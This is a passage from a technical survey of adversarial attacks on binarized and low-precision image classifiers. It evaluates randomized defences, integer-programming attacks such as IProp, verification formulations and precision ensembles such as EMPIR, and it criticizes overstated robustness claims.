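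So the original experiment is weak evidence of robustness. The attack took one draw per step, and only the 64-kernel random network had a reported result at 1,000 iterations. The Carlini-Wagner attack is also poorly suited to a random network, because it searches for the smallest change that works. An image that barely crosses the decision boundary of one drawn network may be classified correctly by the next. An attacker can counter this by raising $\kappa$, which makes the attack search for more confident errors, and by checking each image on many draws.

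Averaging removes noise but not bias. The network's activations still pass through sign functions, so the attacker is averaging surrogate gradients. If these point the wrong way on average, a thousand draws will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

### A harder search or a more robust classifier

Random weights could raise accuracy under attack in two ways. They could make adversarial examples harder to find, or they could change the classifier so that it has fewer of them. The second effect concerns the averaged classifier

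$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_W\,[f_W(x)],$$

where $f_W$ is the network with one particular draw of weights $W$. A defender can approximate $F$ by running the network many times and averaging its outputs.

$F$ differs from the deterministic binary network. If a unit's weighted sum is roughly normal over the draws, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its sign averages $2\Phi(m/s)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a step. Since the mean weights are the full-precision latent ones, the averaged layer behaves much like a full-precision layer with a smooth activation. There's little reason to expect this to improve robustness, since nearly all the full-precision networks in the same study fell to zero accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. However, the resemblance is only approximate, because later layers process each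 draw before the averaging.

The transfer results come closest to testing the classifier itself directly. Among PGD-trained networks, the random ones trailed the deterministic binary ones by 19 to 39 points. Galloway and colleagues concluded that PGD training was more effective against transfer attacks because it improves the decision boundary, whereas randomness confuses the attacker. But their random networks also had PGD training, so the randomness seems to have undone some of its benefit. They didn't report transfer results for random networks without PGD training or test a classifier that votes over many draws.

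The protection that randomness gives also depends on whether the attacker can try again. If an image fools the network on one in three random draws of the weights, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Athalye and colleagues used a much stricter standard in some of their tests of other random defences, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

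### Has anyone broken this defence?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, wrote that the random approach of Galloway and colleagues "has been shown to exhibit fake robustness", citing Athalye and colleagues. But Athalye and colleagues didn't test or cite this defence. They broke other random defences, so the citation supports the claim only by analogy.

The closest analogy is stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units with probabilities that depend on the size of their outputs. Its inventors tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step, fixed a numerical instability in the gradient, and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to zero at ε = 0.031.

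Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its inventors tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack over many more patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set. When they optimized over the whole distribution of patterns, accuracy fell to zero at ε = 0.031, even under the ten-out-of-ten standard.

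Those two networks had ordinary activations, so their gradients were noisy but usable. A random binarized network needs a surrogate as well. Athalye and colleagues combined the two methods against image transformations that are both random and non-differentiable, such as one that deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, and that attack also brought accuracy to zero. The surrogate was a closer approximation there than it would be for a layer of sign functions, because those transformations return roughly the same image.

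No one appears to have published an averaged-gradient attack on the 2017 random layer. Gupta and Ajanthan developed stronger attacks on binarized networks, but aimed them at networks without random gradients. An averaged-gradient attack would be easy to test, since Galloway and colleagues released their code and the networks are small. It would probably succeed, because accuracy fell with more iterations and similar defences fared badly, but how far accuracy would drop is unknown.

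### Random quantization with 16 levels

A later defence was tested against attacks that average over random draws. In *Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks*, Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind (2023) randomized activations instead of weights. Their quantizer rounds a number to one of 16 evenly spaced levels, with probabilities that favour nearby levels, and $\alpha$ limits how far away the chosen level can be. With two levels at -1 and +1, the formula they started from gives exactly the hard-sigmoid draw. They applied the quantizer to the input image and to the features entering the final classifier, then combined the predictions from many draws.

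Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{class}}+\beta\,I(\tilde X;\tilde T)+\mu\,(b_1-b_0).$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\tilde X$ is the randomly quantized image, and $\tilde T$ is the randomly quantized features. $I$ is their mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The last term penalizes wide gaps between levels in the features, because they amplify the noise. Mutual information equals $H(\tilde T)-H(\tilde T|\tilde X)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Farkya and colleagues wanted to raise $H(\tilde T|\tilde X)$ so that different draws would produce different features. They say penalizing mutual information is equivalent to this, but that holds only if $H(\tilde T)$ stays fixed. Training can also lower mutual information by making the features less varied overall.

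They attacked the networks with 10 to 40 steps of PGD, averaged over up to 16 draws, and passed gradients through the quantizer with the smooth approximation used in training. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Draws | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 91.7% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Random quantization of the input only | 16 | 86.7% | 49.0% | 18.8% |
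| Full defence | 16 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 24.8% |
| Full defence | 1 | 78.8% | 70.1% | 54.1% |

Going from one draw to 16 lowered the full defence's accuracy by 17 points at ε = 0.02 and 29 points at ε = 0.1, so a large part of the apparent robustness against the single-draw attack was noise. The true loss may be larger, because the classifier also seems to have combined 16 draws in the 16-draw test and used only one in the other, which would have helped the defence in the 16-draw test. Clean accuracy changed with the number of draws too, even though clean images involve no attack.

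The 53% isn't a lower bound either, because Farkya and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as they gave the attacker more draws. They argued that the extra computation burdens the attacker, who needs full-precision arithmetic while their network runs on 4-bit activations. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument in 2018, saying that a defence isn't more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack.

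The attack was also probably weaker than it could have been, against the defended networks as well as the undefended one. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only about two points, but PGD with a budget that large should reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to almost zero.

Most of the measured gain came from adding random quantization to the input, which raised accuracy at ε = 0.02 from 8% to 49%. The information-theoretic training and the second quantizer together added four points. With a small network on MNIST, the best results came with $\beta=0$, which turns off the mutual-information term. Some of the remaining gain may be real, since noise on the input changes the averaged classifier, but these experiments can't distinguish that from the effect of an attack that stopped too early.

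### Random precision

Other defences randomly choose how many bits the network computes with and leave the weights unchanged. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) started from an adversarially trained network and found that attacks computed at one precision transferred poorly to others. It proposed switching precision at random during both training and use. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) applied random precision switching to specialized chips to make networks more robust and more efficient.

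*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) defends speech recognition systems by switching at random between a 32-bit and two 16-bit floating-point formats, which are far more precise than binary weights. On English recordings, a Carlini-Wagner attack computed for one format and designed to make the system transcribe a chosen sentence failed to produce that exact sentence 28% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. Random switching can stop such an attack at most about two-thirds of the time, because the system picks the attacker's format one time in three.

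Pizarro and colleagues then averaged the attack's loss over all three formats. They tested this attack on German models, and it produced the exact target sentence every time. It used 1,000 iterations instead of the earlier 4,000 and lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by only about one to two decibels compared with the ordinary attack.

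## Attacks by integer programming

An attacker who averages over random draws still has to follow a surrogate gradient. Khalil and colleagues attacked the discrete network directly, without gradients. They wrote a trained binarized network as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. General-purpose software such as Gurobi can solve it. If the solver finishes, it returns the most damaging perturbation within the budget.

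### The network as a mixed-integer program

The networks are fully connected, with binary weights in every layer and binary activations in every hidden layer. The attacker starts with an image $x$ that the network assigns to one class, the prediction, and tries to make another class, the target, score higher. For a network with $D$ hidden layers, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & a_{D+1,\text{target}}-a_{D+1,\text{prediction}}\\
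\text{subject to}\quad & a_{1,j}=\sum_i w_{1,i,j}\,(x_i+p_i)\\
& a_{l,j}=\sum_i w_{l,i,j}\,(2h_{l-1,i}-1), && l=2,\dots,D+1\\
& L_{l,j}(1-h_{l,j})\le a_{l,j}\le U_{l,j}\,h_{l,j}, && l=1,\dots,D\\
& -\varepsilon\le p_i\le\varepsilon,\quad 0\le x_i+p_i\le 1,\quad h_{l,j}\in\{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $p_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, and $a_{l,j}$ is the pre-activation of neuron $j$ in layer $l$. The variable $h_{l,j}$ is 1 if the neuron outputs +1 and 0 if it outputs -1, so $2h_{l,j}-1$ is the neuron's output. The objective is the target class's score minus the originally predicted class's score, and the attack succeeds if this is positive.

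The constraints with $L$ and $U$ encode the sign function. They are "big-M" constraints, a standard way to switch an inequality on or off with a large constant. $L$ and $U$ are lower and upper bounds on the pre-activation $a$, easily computed from the image and the budget. If $h=1$, the constraints become $0\le a\le U$, and if $h=0$, they become $L\le a\le 0$, so $h$ has to match the sign of $a$. When $a$ is zero, either value of $h$ satisfies them, although the real neuron outputs +1. Batch normalization can also be included in the program, because after training it is a fixed linear transformation.

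The perturbation $p$ determines all the other variables. The solver finds the best $p$ by branch and bound. It first lets every $h$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is quick to solve. The optimal value of this relaxation is an upper bound on what any perturbation can achieve. The solver then picks an $h$ with a fractional value and solves the relaxation again, once with $h=0$ and once with $h=1$. It keeps splitting, and drops any branch whose upper bound is no better than the best attack found so far.

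This takes longer when the upper bounds are loose, and big-M constraints make them loose. For example, a second-layer neuron with 100 inputs has a pre-activation between -100 and 100. If the pre-activation is 10, the real neuron outputs +1, but in the relaxation $10\le 100h$ only requires $h$ to be at least 0.1, which corresponds to an output of -0.8. With this much slack at every neuron, the relaxation greatly overestimates what the attacker can do, so the solver has to keep splitting.

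Khalil and colleagues think this weakness explains much of the running time. At ε = 0.01, the solver took 27 seconds on average for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and it solved every case. With 200 neurons per layer, the average was 777 seconds. At larger budgets, most runs reached the 1,800-second limit.

### An attack that the surrogate gradient misses

A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how an adversarial example can exist where the surrogate gradient is zero. Suppose the network has ±1 weights, no batch normalization and 100 inputs, all mid-grey (0.5). The neurons' pre-activations are 5, 5 and 20, so all three output +1, and the network outputs their majority vote. The perturbation budget is ε = 0.1.

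The hard tanh surrogate has zero slope beyond ±1, so it blocks the gradient at all three neurons, and FGSM and PGD have no gradient from which to compute a step. Starting PGD from a random point doesn't help. If each input changes by a random amount between -0.1 and 0.1, a neuron's sum shifts with a standard deviation of about 0.58, but the first two neurons need a shift of 4 before their gradient reappears.

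Now suppose that the first two neurons have the same weight on 80 of the 100 inputs. The attacker lowers those inputs by 0.1 where the shared weight is +1, raises them by 0.1 where it is -1, and leaves the other 20 unchanged. Both pre-activations fall by $80\times0.1=8$, from 5 to -3, so both neurons switch to -1. The third neuron's pre-activation stays positive, because no perturbation within the budget can bring it below $20-100\times0.1=10$, but the majority is now -1.

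An integer program finds this attack because it uses the weights of all three neurons together. It can also prove that no attack exists. If the first two neurons had matching weights on only 40 inputs, changing any of the other 60 would lower one sum and raise the other by the same amount. The two sums add up to 10 and could fall by at most $2\times40\times0.1=8$ in total, so they could never both be negative. That network would be robust at this budget, but its surrogate gradient would also be zero.

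This example is harder for gradient attacks than a typical network would be, because batch normalization usually leaves many pre-activations between -1 and 1. A surrogate with a slope of 1 everywhere would also solve it. The gradient at each input then depends on the sum of the three neurons' weights. Where the first two neurons' weights agree, they determine the gradient's sign, so a single FGSM step lowers both pre-activations by 8. On the other 20 inputs, the step follows the third neuron's weights and can raise one of the first two pre-activations by at most 2, which still leaves it at -1 or lower. Removing the cut-off therefore improves the attack here, although Courbariaux and colleagues found that it made training worse.

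### IProp

The full program soon becomes too slow, so Khalil and colleagues also developed IProp (integer propagation), which solves a small program for each layer instead.

IProp starts at the last hidden layer. A neuron there affects the objective through the difference between its weight to the target class and its weight to the predicted class. If the weights are equal, the neuron doesn't matter. If the target's weight is +1 and the prediction's is -1, the attacker wants the neuron to output +1, and in the opposite case -1. This gives an ideal activation for every neuron that matters. A small budget can rarely produce all of them at once, so IProp works toward them gradually:

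1. Run the current image through the network and note which neurons in the last hidden layer already have their ideal activation.
2. Choose $S$ of the remaining neurons at random. These and the neurons that are already ideal become the targets.
3. Find the ±1 activations in the layer below that would produce as many of the targets as possible. If several solutions are equally good, prefer the one that changes the fewest current activations, because it should be easier to produce.
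4. Use that solution as the target for the next layer down, and continue to the first hidden layer.
5. Find a perturbation within the budget that produces as many of the first layer's targets as possible.
6. Run the perturbed image through the real network, and keep the perturbation if the objective has improved. Then start again with a new random choice.

The search ends when it reaches a local optimum or runs out of time. The small programs are NP-hard, like the full one, but each involves a single layer. The solver usually needed a few seconds for each, and Khalil and colleagues stopped it after ten.

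In the three-neuron network, the ideal activation is -1 for all three neurons. With $S=1$, IProp might try the third neuron first, fail to flip it and discard the attempt. If it tries the first neuron, it succeeds and keeps the result, because the vote is closer even though the majority hasn't changed. It can then add the second neuron as a target, and the program for the inputs finds the change that flips both.

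The choice of $S$ matters because a large set of targets may require more than the pixel budget allows, while a small set slows progress. Khalil and colleagues began with 5% of the layer's width and halved $S$ after every five iterations without improvement. In many of their tests, this adaptive rule matched or nearly matched the best fixed value.

IProp can also start from a perturbation that another attack has found, and starting from the result of five seconds of FGSM could raise its success rate considerably. So the surrogate gradient contained some useful information about these networks, even if following it alone wasn't enough.

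### IProp against iterated FGSM

Khalil and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Five networks had two hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons each, and another three had three, four or five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Their accuracy was 90% to 95% on MNIST and 80% to 90% on Fashion-MNIST. They attacked the networks using 100 test images from each set, always targeting the class with the second-highest score.

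Every method had a three-minute limit, according to the description of the experiment, but the 777-second average shows that the full program ran longer at least sometimes. The gradient attack was FGSM, repeated in small steps with the hard tanh surrogate. Khalil and colleagues call it PGD in the abstract of their 2019 conference version.

On small networks with small budgets, where the solver could find the optimal attack, IProp's success rate was close to optimal, while iterated FGSM's was often far lower. IProp also scaled better than the full program to larger networks, and it beat FGSM on nearly every network at the budgets tested, some as small as 0.005. More time would probably not have helped FGSM much, since it improved little after about the first 30 seconds. IProp typically overtook it a few seconds later.

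The gradient attack therefore missed adversarial examples for these networks. The solver's optimum shows how much the attack missed, which makes this stronger evidence than a warning sign such as a transfer attack outperforming a white-box one. This result confirms for small, fully connected networks what Galloway and colleagues' transfer results had suggested for convolutional ones.

The experiment tested only one gradient attack with one surrogate, possibly not in its best form, so it doesn't show that every gradient attack on a binarized network must fail. Khalil and colleagues describe taking gradients from an approximate network in which hard tanh replaces the sign function. In their plot for a network with three layers of 30 neurons, the outputs of one such approximation looked very different from the real network's as a single input varied. If their attack also used the approximation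 on the forward pass, it targeted the wrong network, and attacks that did this were much weaker in Athalye and colleagues' tests. Gupta and Ajanthan later achieved near-perfect success against binarized networks with a gradient attack that rescales the logits.

The experiment also included no full-precision networks, so it can't show whether binarization makes a classifier more or less robust. Each attack had only one target class, so even if a solved program found no attack, the image might still be open to attack through one of the other eight wrong classes.

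Khalil and colleagues hoped to use their attacks for adversarial training, but solving the full integer program was too slow. They left training with IProp to future work.

### Tighter constraints for one neuron

IProp can find attacks but can't rule them out. The full integer program can do both, because the solver keeps an upper bound on the objective. Once that bound drops to zero or below, no perturbation within the budget can make the target class win. Satisfiability solvers, which work with logical formulas, can also prove this, but integer programs adapt more easily to different kinds of attack. Limiting the total change to an image, or the region an attacker can change, takes only a few extra constraints.

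Much of the later work on integer programming has tried to make these proofs faster. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (Lazarus and Kochenderfer, 2022) proposed a simple formulation that uses the network's structure. Other researchers have tried to tighten the relaxation.

Han and Gómez (2021), in *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks*, worked out the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron. This is its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every valid combination of the neuron's inputs and output. The simplest case is a neuron with an even number $n$ of ±1 inputs and no bias. Let $s_j$ be +1 if input $j$ matches its weight and -1 if it doesn't, and let $y=2h-1$ be the neuron's output. Then, for every subset $J$ of the inputs,

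$$-n\,h\;\le\;\sum_{j\in J}(s_j-y)\;\le\;(n-2)(1-h).$$

If the neuron outputs +1, the left inequality allows at most half of the inputs to differ from their weights. If it outputs -1, the right inequality allows fewer than half to match. When $J$ contains all the inputs, the inequalities are essentially the pair of big-M constraints, and the inequalities for smaller subsets tighten the relaxation.

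For example, suppose a neuron has four inputs and three of them match. Its sum is 2, so it outputs +1. The big-M constraint $2\le4h$ allows $h$ as low as 0.5. If $J$ contains the three matching inputs, the right inequality becomes $6(1-h)\le2(1-h)$, which is true only when $h=1$.

A neuron's $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, too many to list, so the solver adds only inequalities that the current relaxation violates. Even so, adding them may slow verification overall. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, tested them on Han and Gómez's six networks, which have one or two hidden layers and take black-and-white images. For a network with one layer of 128 neurons and a budget of one flipped pixel, the inequalities cut the relaxation's average upper bound from 80.7 to 15.9 but increased verification time from 4.5 to 8.6 seconds.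 They made verification slower on all six networks at every budget.

*Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming* (Lubczyk and Neto, 2024) extended the approach to pairs of neurons in the same layer. According to Kim and Luedtke, this tightened the relaxation somewhat further.

### Ruling out activations layer by layer

Kim and Luedtke made two improvements. Their formulation allows zero weights, so it also covers ternary networks with binary activations, although they trained their test networks with a standard method for binary networks. It also removes the ambiguity at zero. Because pixel values come in steps of 1/255, any sum below a neuron's threshold is below it by at least a fixed amount, and the constraints can require that gap.

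Earlier programs had to test each wrong class separately, which meant nine runs for every digit. Kim and Luedtke combined them by adding a 0-or-1 variable $z_t$ for each wrong class $t$ and requiring exactly one of these variables to be 1. The objective then contains products $z_t h_i$, where $h_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the last hidden layer, and a linear program can't handle products. They replaced each one with a new variable $v_{ti}\ge 0$ and the constraints

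$$v_{ti}\le z_t,\qquad \sum_t v_{ti}=h_i.$$

These constraints force $v_{ti}$ to equal $h_i$ for the chosen class and zero for the rest. On the nine test networks, the single program ran 3.3 to 6.5 times as fast as the separate ones.

The other improvement is to work out what each layer can output before solving the whole program. The method starts by computing the range of every pre-activation in the first hidden layer. If a range doesn't cross the neuron's threshold, the solver can treat the neuron's output as a constant. In the three-neuron example, the third neuron's range is 10 to 30, so $h_3=1$. Constants in one layer narrow the ranges in the next, which may produce more constants there.

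Some pairs of neurons can each change output individually, but not in every combination. A small program tests a combination by maximizing or minimizing one neuron's sum while fixing the other's output. If the first neuron still can't reach its threshold, the combination is impossible, and an inequality such as $h_i+h_k\le1$ excludes it. Each check involves one layer and no big-M constraints, so it is much easier to solve than the full problem.

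This helps, for example, in the version of the three-neuron network whose first two neurons agree on 40 inputs. Either of those neurons can switch to -1, but not both at once, so $h_1+h_2\ge1$. Without this inequality, the relaxation allows $h_1+h_2$ to be as low as 2/15, and the third neuron is outvoted. With it, at least two of the three neurons must output +1, and the solver can prove the network robust without splitting. In their experiments, Kim and Luedtke looked for such pairs only from the second hidden layer onward. They expected to find few in the first because the networks are dense and the budgets are small compared with the 784 inputs, so one perturbation can usually push both neurons as far as the budget allows.

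They tested the method on MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and up to 500 neurons per layer. For each network they chose ten images, one of each digit, and searched for the largest budget at which they could prove the classification safe within an hour. Most tests used the $L_1$ distance, which adds up the changes to all pixels. The table covers 445 problems. Its averages are geometric means, so a few very slow runs affect them less.

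| Formulation | Solved within an hour | Average time | Average number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 376 | 212 s | 9,228 |
| With Han and Gómez's inequalities | 370 | 259 s | 9,501 |
| With constant neurons | 388 | 41 s | 78 |
| With constant neurons and pair inequalities | 431 | 26 s | 7 |

The gain was greatest for deep networks. For the largest network, with four hidden layers and 1,100 hidden neurons, the average verifiable $L_1$ budget was 0.64 with a separate program for each class, 2.17 with the single program and 3.88 with both kinds of added constraint. A budget of 3.88 is slightly less than the change needed to turn four black pixels white.

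Kim and Luedtke also tested one network, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, under the $L_\infty$ limit that FGSM and PGD normally use. The average verified budget rose from 0.018 with separate programs to 0.026 with the single program and 0.032 with everything included. Constant neurons alone didn't help, probably because an attacker who can change every pixel a little can move most first-layer neurons across their thresholds.

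A budget of 0.032 is about a tenth of the 0.3 at which Galloway and colleagues reported 78% accuracy for their binary network. The two networks differ, and verification may fail at a larger budget either because an attack exists or because the solver ran out of time. But even for a network this small, integer programming could prove robustness only at budgets far below those in the original claims.

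## Ternary and few-bit networks, and ensembles that mix precisions

The attacks so far mostly concern networks with two-valued activations. Many networks on phones and embedded chips use a few more bits, and researchers have claimed robustness for those too. An $n$-bit number has $2^n$ possible levels, so two bits give four levels and four bits give 16. A ternary weight has three levels, equivalent to $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits.

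If coarse rounding protects a network, the protection should fade gradually as the number of bits grows. But if the sign function only interferes with the attacker's gradient, the apparent protection could disappear as soon as activations have a few levels.

### From one bit to four

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks at one, two, three and four bits. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At each bit width they trained one network with quantized weights only and another with quantized weights and activations, and always left the first and last layers at full precision. Above one bit, they used a method called DoReFa-Net, which rounds a number $x$ between 0 and 1 to

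$$Q(x,n)=\frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^n-1)\,x\big)}{2^n-1}.$$

They ran five attacks. FGSM, BIM (PGD without the random start) and the Carlini-Wagner attack use the surrogate gradient, and the first two have a budget of 0.03. The other two, ZOO and SPSA, estimate a gradient from the network's output scores alone. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit both | 4-bit both | 1-bit weights only | 2-bit weights only |
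|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% | 11% | 18% |
| BIM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% | 0% | 0% |

Quantizing only the weights gave essentially no protection, even at one bit. The network with binary weights and activations looked robust to FGSM and BIM, but SPSA lowered its accuracy to 16% at the same budget. On SVHN, the corresponding network had 79% accuracy under BIM and 40% under SPSA. In both cases, the gap between SPSA and the other attacks suggests gradient masking.

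At two bits, BIM works as well as it does at full precision. The drop from 66% at one bit to 6% at two is hard to explain if rounding itself protects the network. However, Bernhard and colleagues used different training methods, with different surrogate gradients, for the one-bit and two-bit networks, so the extra levels may not account for the whole drop.

ZOO fails for a different reason. It changes one pixel $i$ at a time by a small amount $h$ and measures how the attack's objective $g$ responds:

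$$\hat g_i=\frac{g(x+he_i)-g(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ selects the pixel. If no activation crosses a rounding boundary, the two values of $g$ are equal and the estimate is zero. If one does cross, the jump divided by a tiny $2h$ gives a huge estimate. SPSA changes all the pixels at once in random directions and averages many such measurements, so it copes better with a staircase.

When ZOO succeeded against the fully binarized network, it needed an average $L_2$ change of 0.1, compared with 0.78 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Bernhard and colleagues took this as a sign that ZOO estimated the gradient better on those images. A simpler explanation is that ZOO succeeded only on images that were already close to a decision boundary.

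### Why examples transferred poorly

Bernhard and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made on a network of one precision against networks of another. On CIFAR-10, BIM examples from the full-precision network left the 4-bit network with 26% accuracy, the 2-bit network with 32% and the fully binarized network with 64%. Examples made on the fully binarized network barely worked on the full-precision one, whose accuracy was still 88%.

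They offered two explanations. The first is that rounding can cancel a perturbation by sending the original and altered values to the same level. The second is that networks with different precisions have gradients that point in different directions. The cosine similarity between their gradients, which is 1 for gradients with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was close to 0, especially when one network was fully binarized.

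But they trained each network separately and didn't include a second full-precision network to show how well examples transfer when precision stays the same. This seems to matter, because BIM examples from the full-precision network left the weight-only networks with 27% to 33% accuracy, with no steady trend between four bits and one. Separate training can't fully explain the poor transfer, though, because *Double-Win Quant* also found poor transfer between different precisions of a single adversarially trained network.

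The transfer results also suggest masking, but only at one bit. Transferred FGSM lowered the fully binarized network's accuracy to 58%, while direct FGSM lowered it only to 66%. At two bits, direct FGSM was much stronger, lowering accuracy to 19%, compared with 41% for transferred FGSM.

### When rounding makes a perturbation larger

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that rounding often amplifies small perturbations instead of removing them. They quantized the activations of a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, and attacked it on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. With 5-bit activations, the network was as accurate as the full-precision one on clean images but nine points less accurate under attack. For a second architecture, VGG-16, the drop was 25 points.

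For example, a 3-bit activation that ranges from 0 to 6 has eight levels about 0.86 apart, and the first rounding boundary is at about 0.43. If an attack moves the activation from 0.10 to 0.40, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. If it moves the activation from 0.40 to 0.45, the rounded value jumps from 0 to 0.86, which makes the change 17 times larger.

Lin and colleagues measured the balance between these effects after the first convolutional layer, on 128 test images. Rounding to 3 bits reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked activations when the attack budget was small, but increased it when the budget was above about 3/255. Later layers enlarged the difference, and more so with fewer bits. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) applied the same idea to the rounding of weights. It proposed measuring the most that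 the rounding error in a layer's weights can stretch an input.

Lin and colleagues tried to stop the growth by controlling each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers that each stretch distances by 1.5 could together stretch them by about 58. They added a penalty to the training loss $L_{\text{class}}$:

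$$L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l\|W_l^\top W_l-I\|^2.$$

The penalty pushes the singular values of each weight matrix $W_l$ toward 1, so that the layer roughly preserves distances. The table shows the effect for $\beta=0.001$.

| Activation precision | Clean, ordinary | FGSM, ordinary | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
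| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. It adds about ten points at full precision, and quantization adds at most another 2.7. The penalty gives no guarantee for the quantized network, because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two activations on either side of a rounding boundary can be arbitrarily close and still round to levels one step apart.

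A stronger attack, PGD, removes nearly all of the gain. With 1-bit activations and a slightly larger penalty, the defended network kept 53% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but only 4% under PGD. The undefended full-precision network fell from 39% under FGSM to 1% under PGD. FGSM therefore overstated the robustness of both networks, and the nine-point gap at 5 bits may be due more to FGSM's failure to find adversarial examples than to a difference in how many each network has.

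This PGD result also shows that 1-bit activations don't always stop gradient attacks. Lin and colleagues used a surrogate gradient on a network with non-binarized weights, and PGD easily fooled it.

Adding the penalty and 1-bit activations to PGD adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%. The gain may be real, although the attack took only ten steps. Without adversarial training, this lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under transferred PGD from 64% to 50%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the method consistently improves black-box robustness.

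### EMPIR, an ensemble of precisions

If adversarial examples transfer poorly between precisions, a defender could run several networks and compare their answers. Bernhard and colleagues tried this with one full-precision network and four fully quantized ones, accepting a CIFAR-10 prediction only when at least four agreed. The ensemble answered for 87% of clean images and was right on 90% of those. It rejected or correctly classified 60% of Carlini-Wagner examples made on the full-precision network. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledged that the ensemble would be useless against an attacker who knew how the device worked.

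Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, made a stronger claim for a similar ensemble, which they tested with white-box attacks. They cited Galloway and colleagues' work as evidence that low-precision networks are more robust, and added a full-precision network to recover accuracy on clean images. In each main experiment, one full-precision and two low-precision networks voted. The bit widths varied:

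- For MNIST, both low-precision networks had 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations.
- For CIFAR-10, one had 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and the other had 2 bits for both.
- For ImageNet, one had 2 bits for both and the other had 4 bits for both.

The table compares the ensembles with single full-precision networks. For FGSM and PGD, the budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets.

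| Network | Clean | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single | 99% | 4% | 14% | 1% |
| MNIST, EMPIR | 99% | 87% | 67% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, single | 75% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, EMPIR | 73% | 49% | 20% | 14% |
| ImageNet, single | 53% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| ImageNet, EMPIR | 55% | 29% | 22% | 12% |

Sen and colleagues reported average gains of 42.6, 15.2 and 10.5 points over four attacks. Much of the improvement came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ran for only 50 iterations. Because that attack has no distance limit, the 87% on MNIST again reflects a failed search. Under PGD, the gains were 17 points on MNIST, 3 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.5 on ImageNet.

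Some of the gain didn't require low precision. On MNIST, an ensemble of three full-precision networks kept 31% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 14% for a single network. EMPIR also beat PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but the adversarial training used a budget of 0.3, about ten times the usual one for that dataset.

A majority vote has no gradient, so Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the networks that had voted for the winning class. A network therefore counted fully until its vote changed and then stopped counting. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, replaced this with a single smooth loss. They averaged the three networks' probabilities for each class and ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. If $f_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives the correct class, the loss and its gradient are

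$$L=-\log\!\Big(\tfrac13\sum_{k=1}^{3}f_k\Big),\qquad \nabla L=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}\,\nabla(-\log f_k).$$

The attack therefore concentrates on the networks that still assign a high probability to the correct class. If the three networks assign it probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, their weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The weights change smoothly as the attack proceeds.

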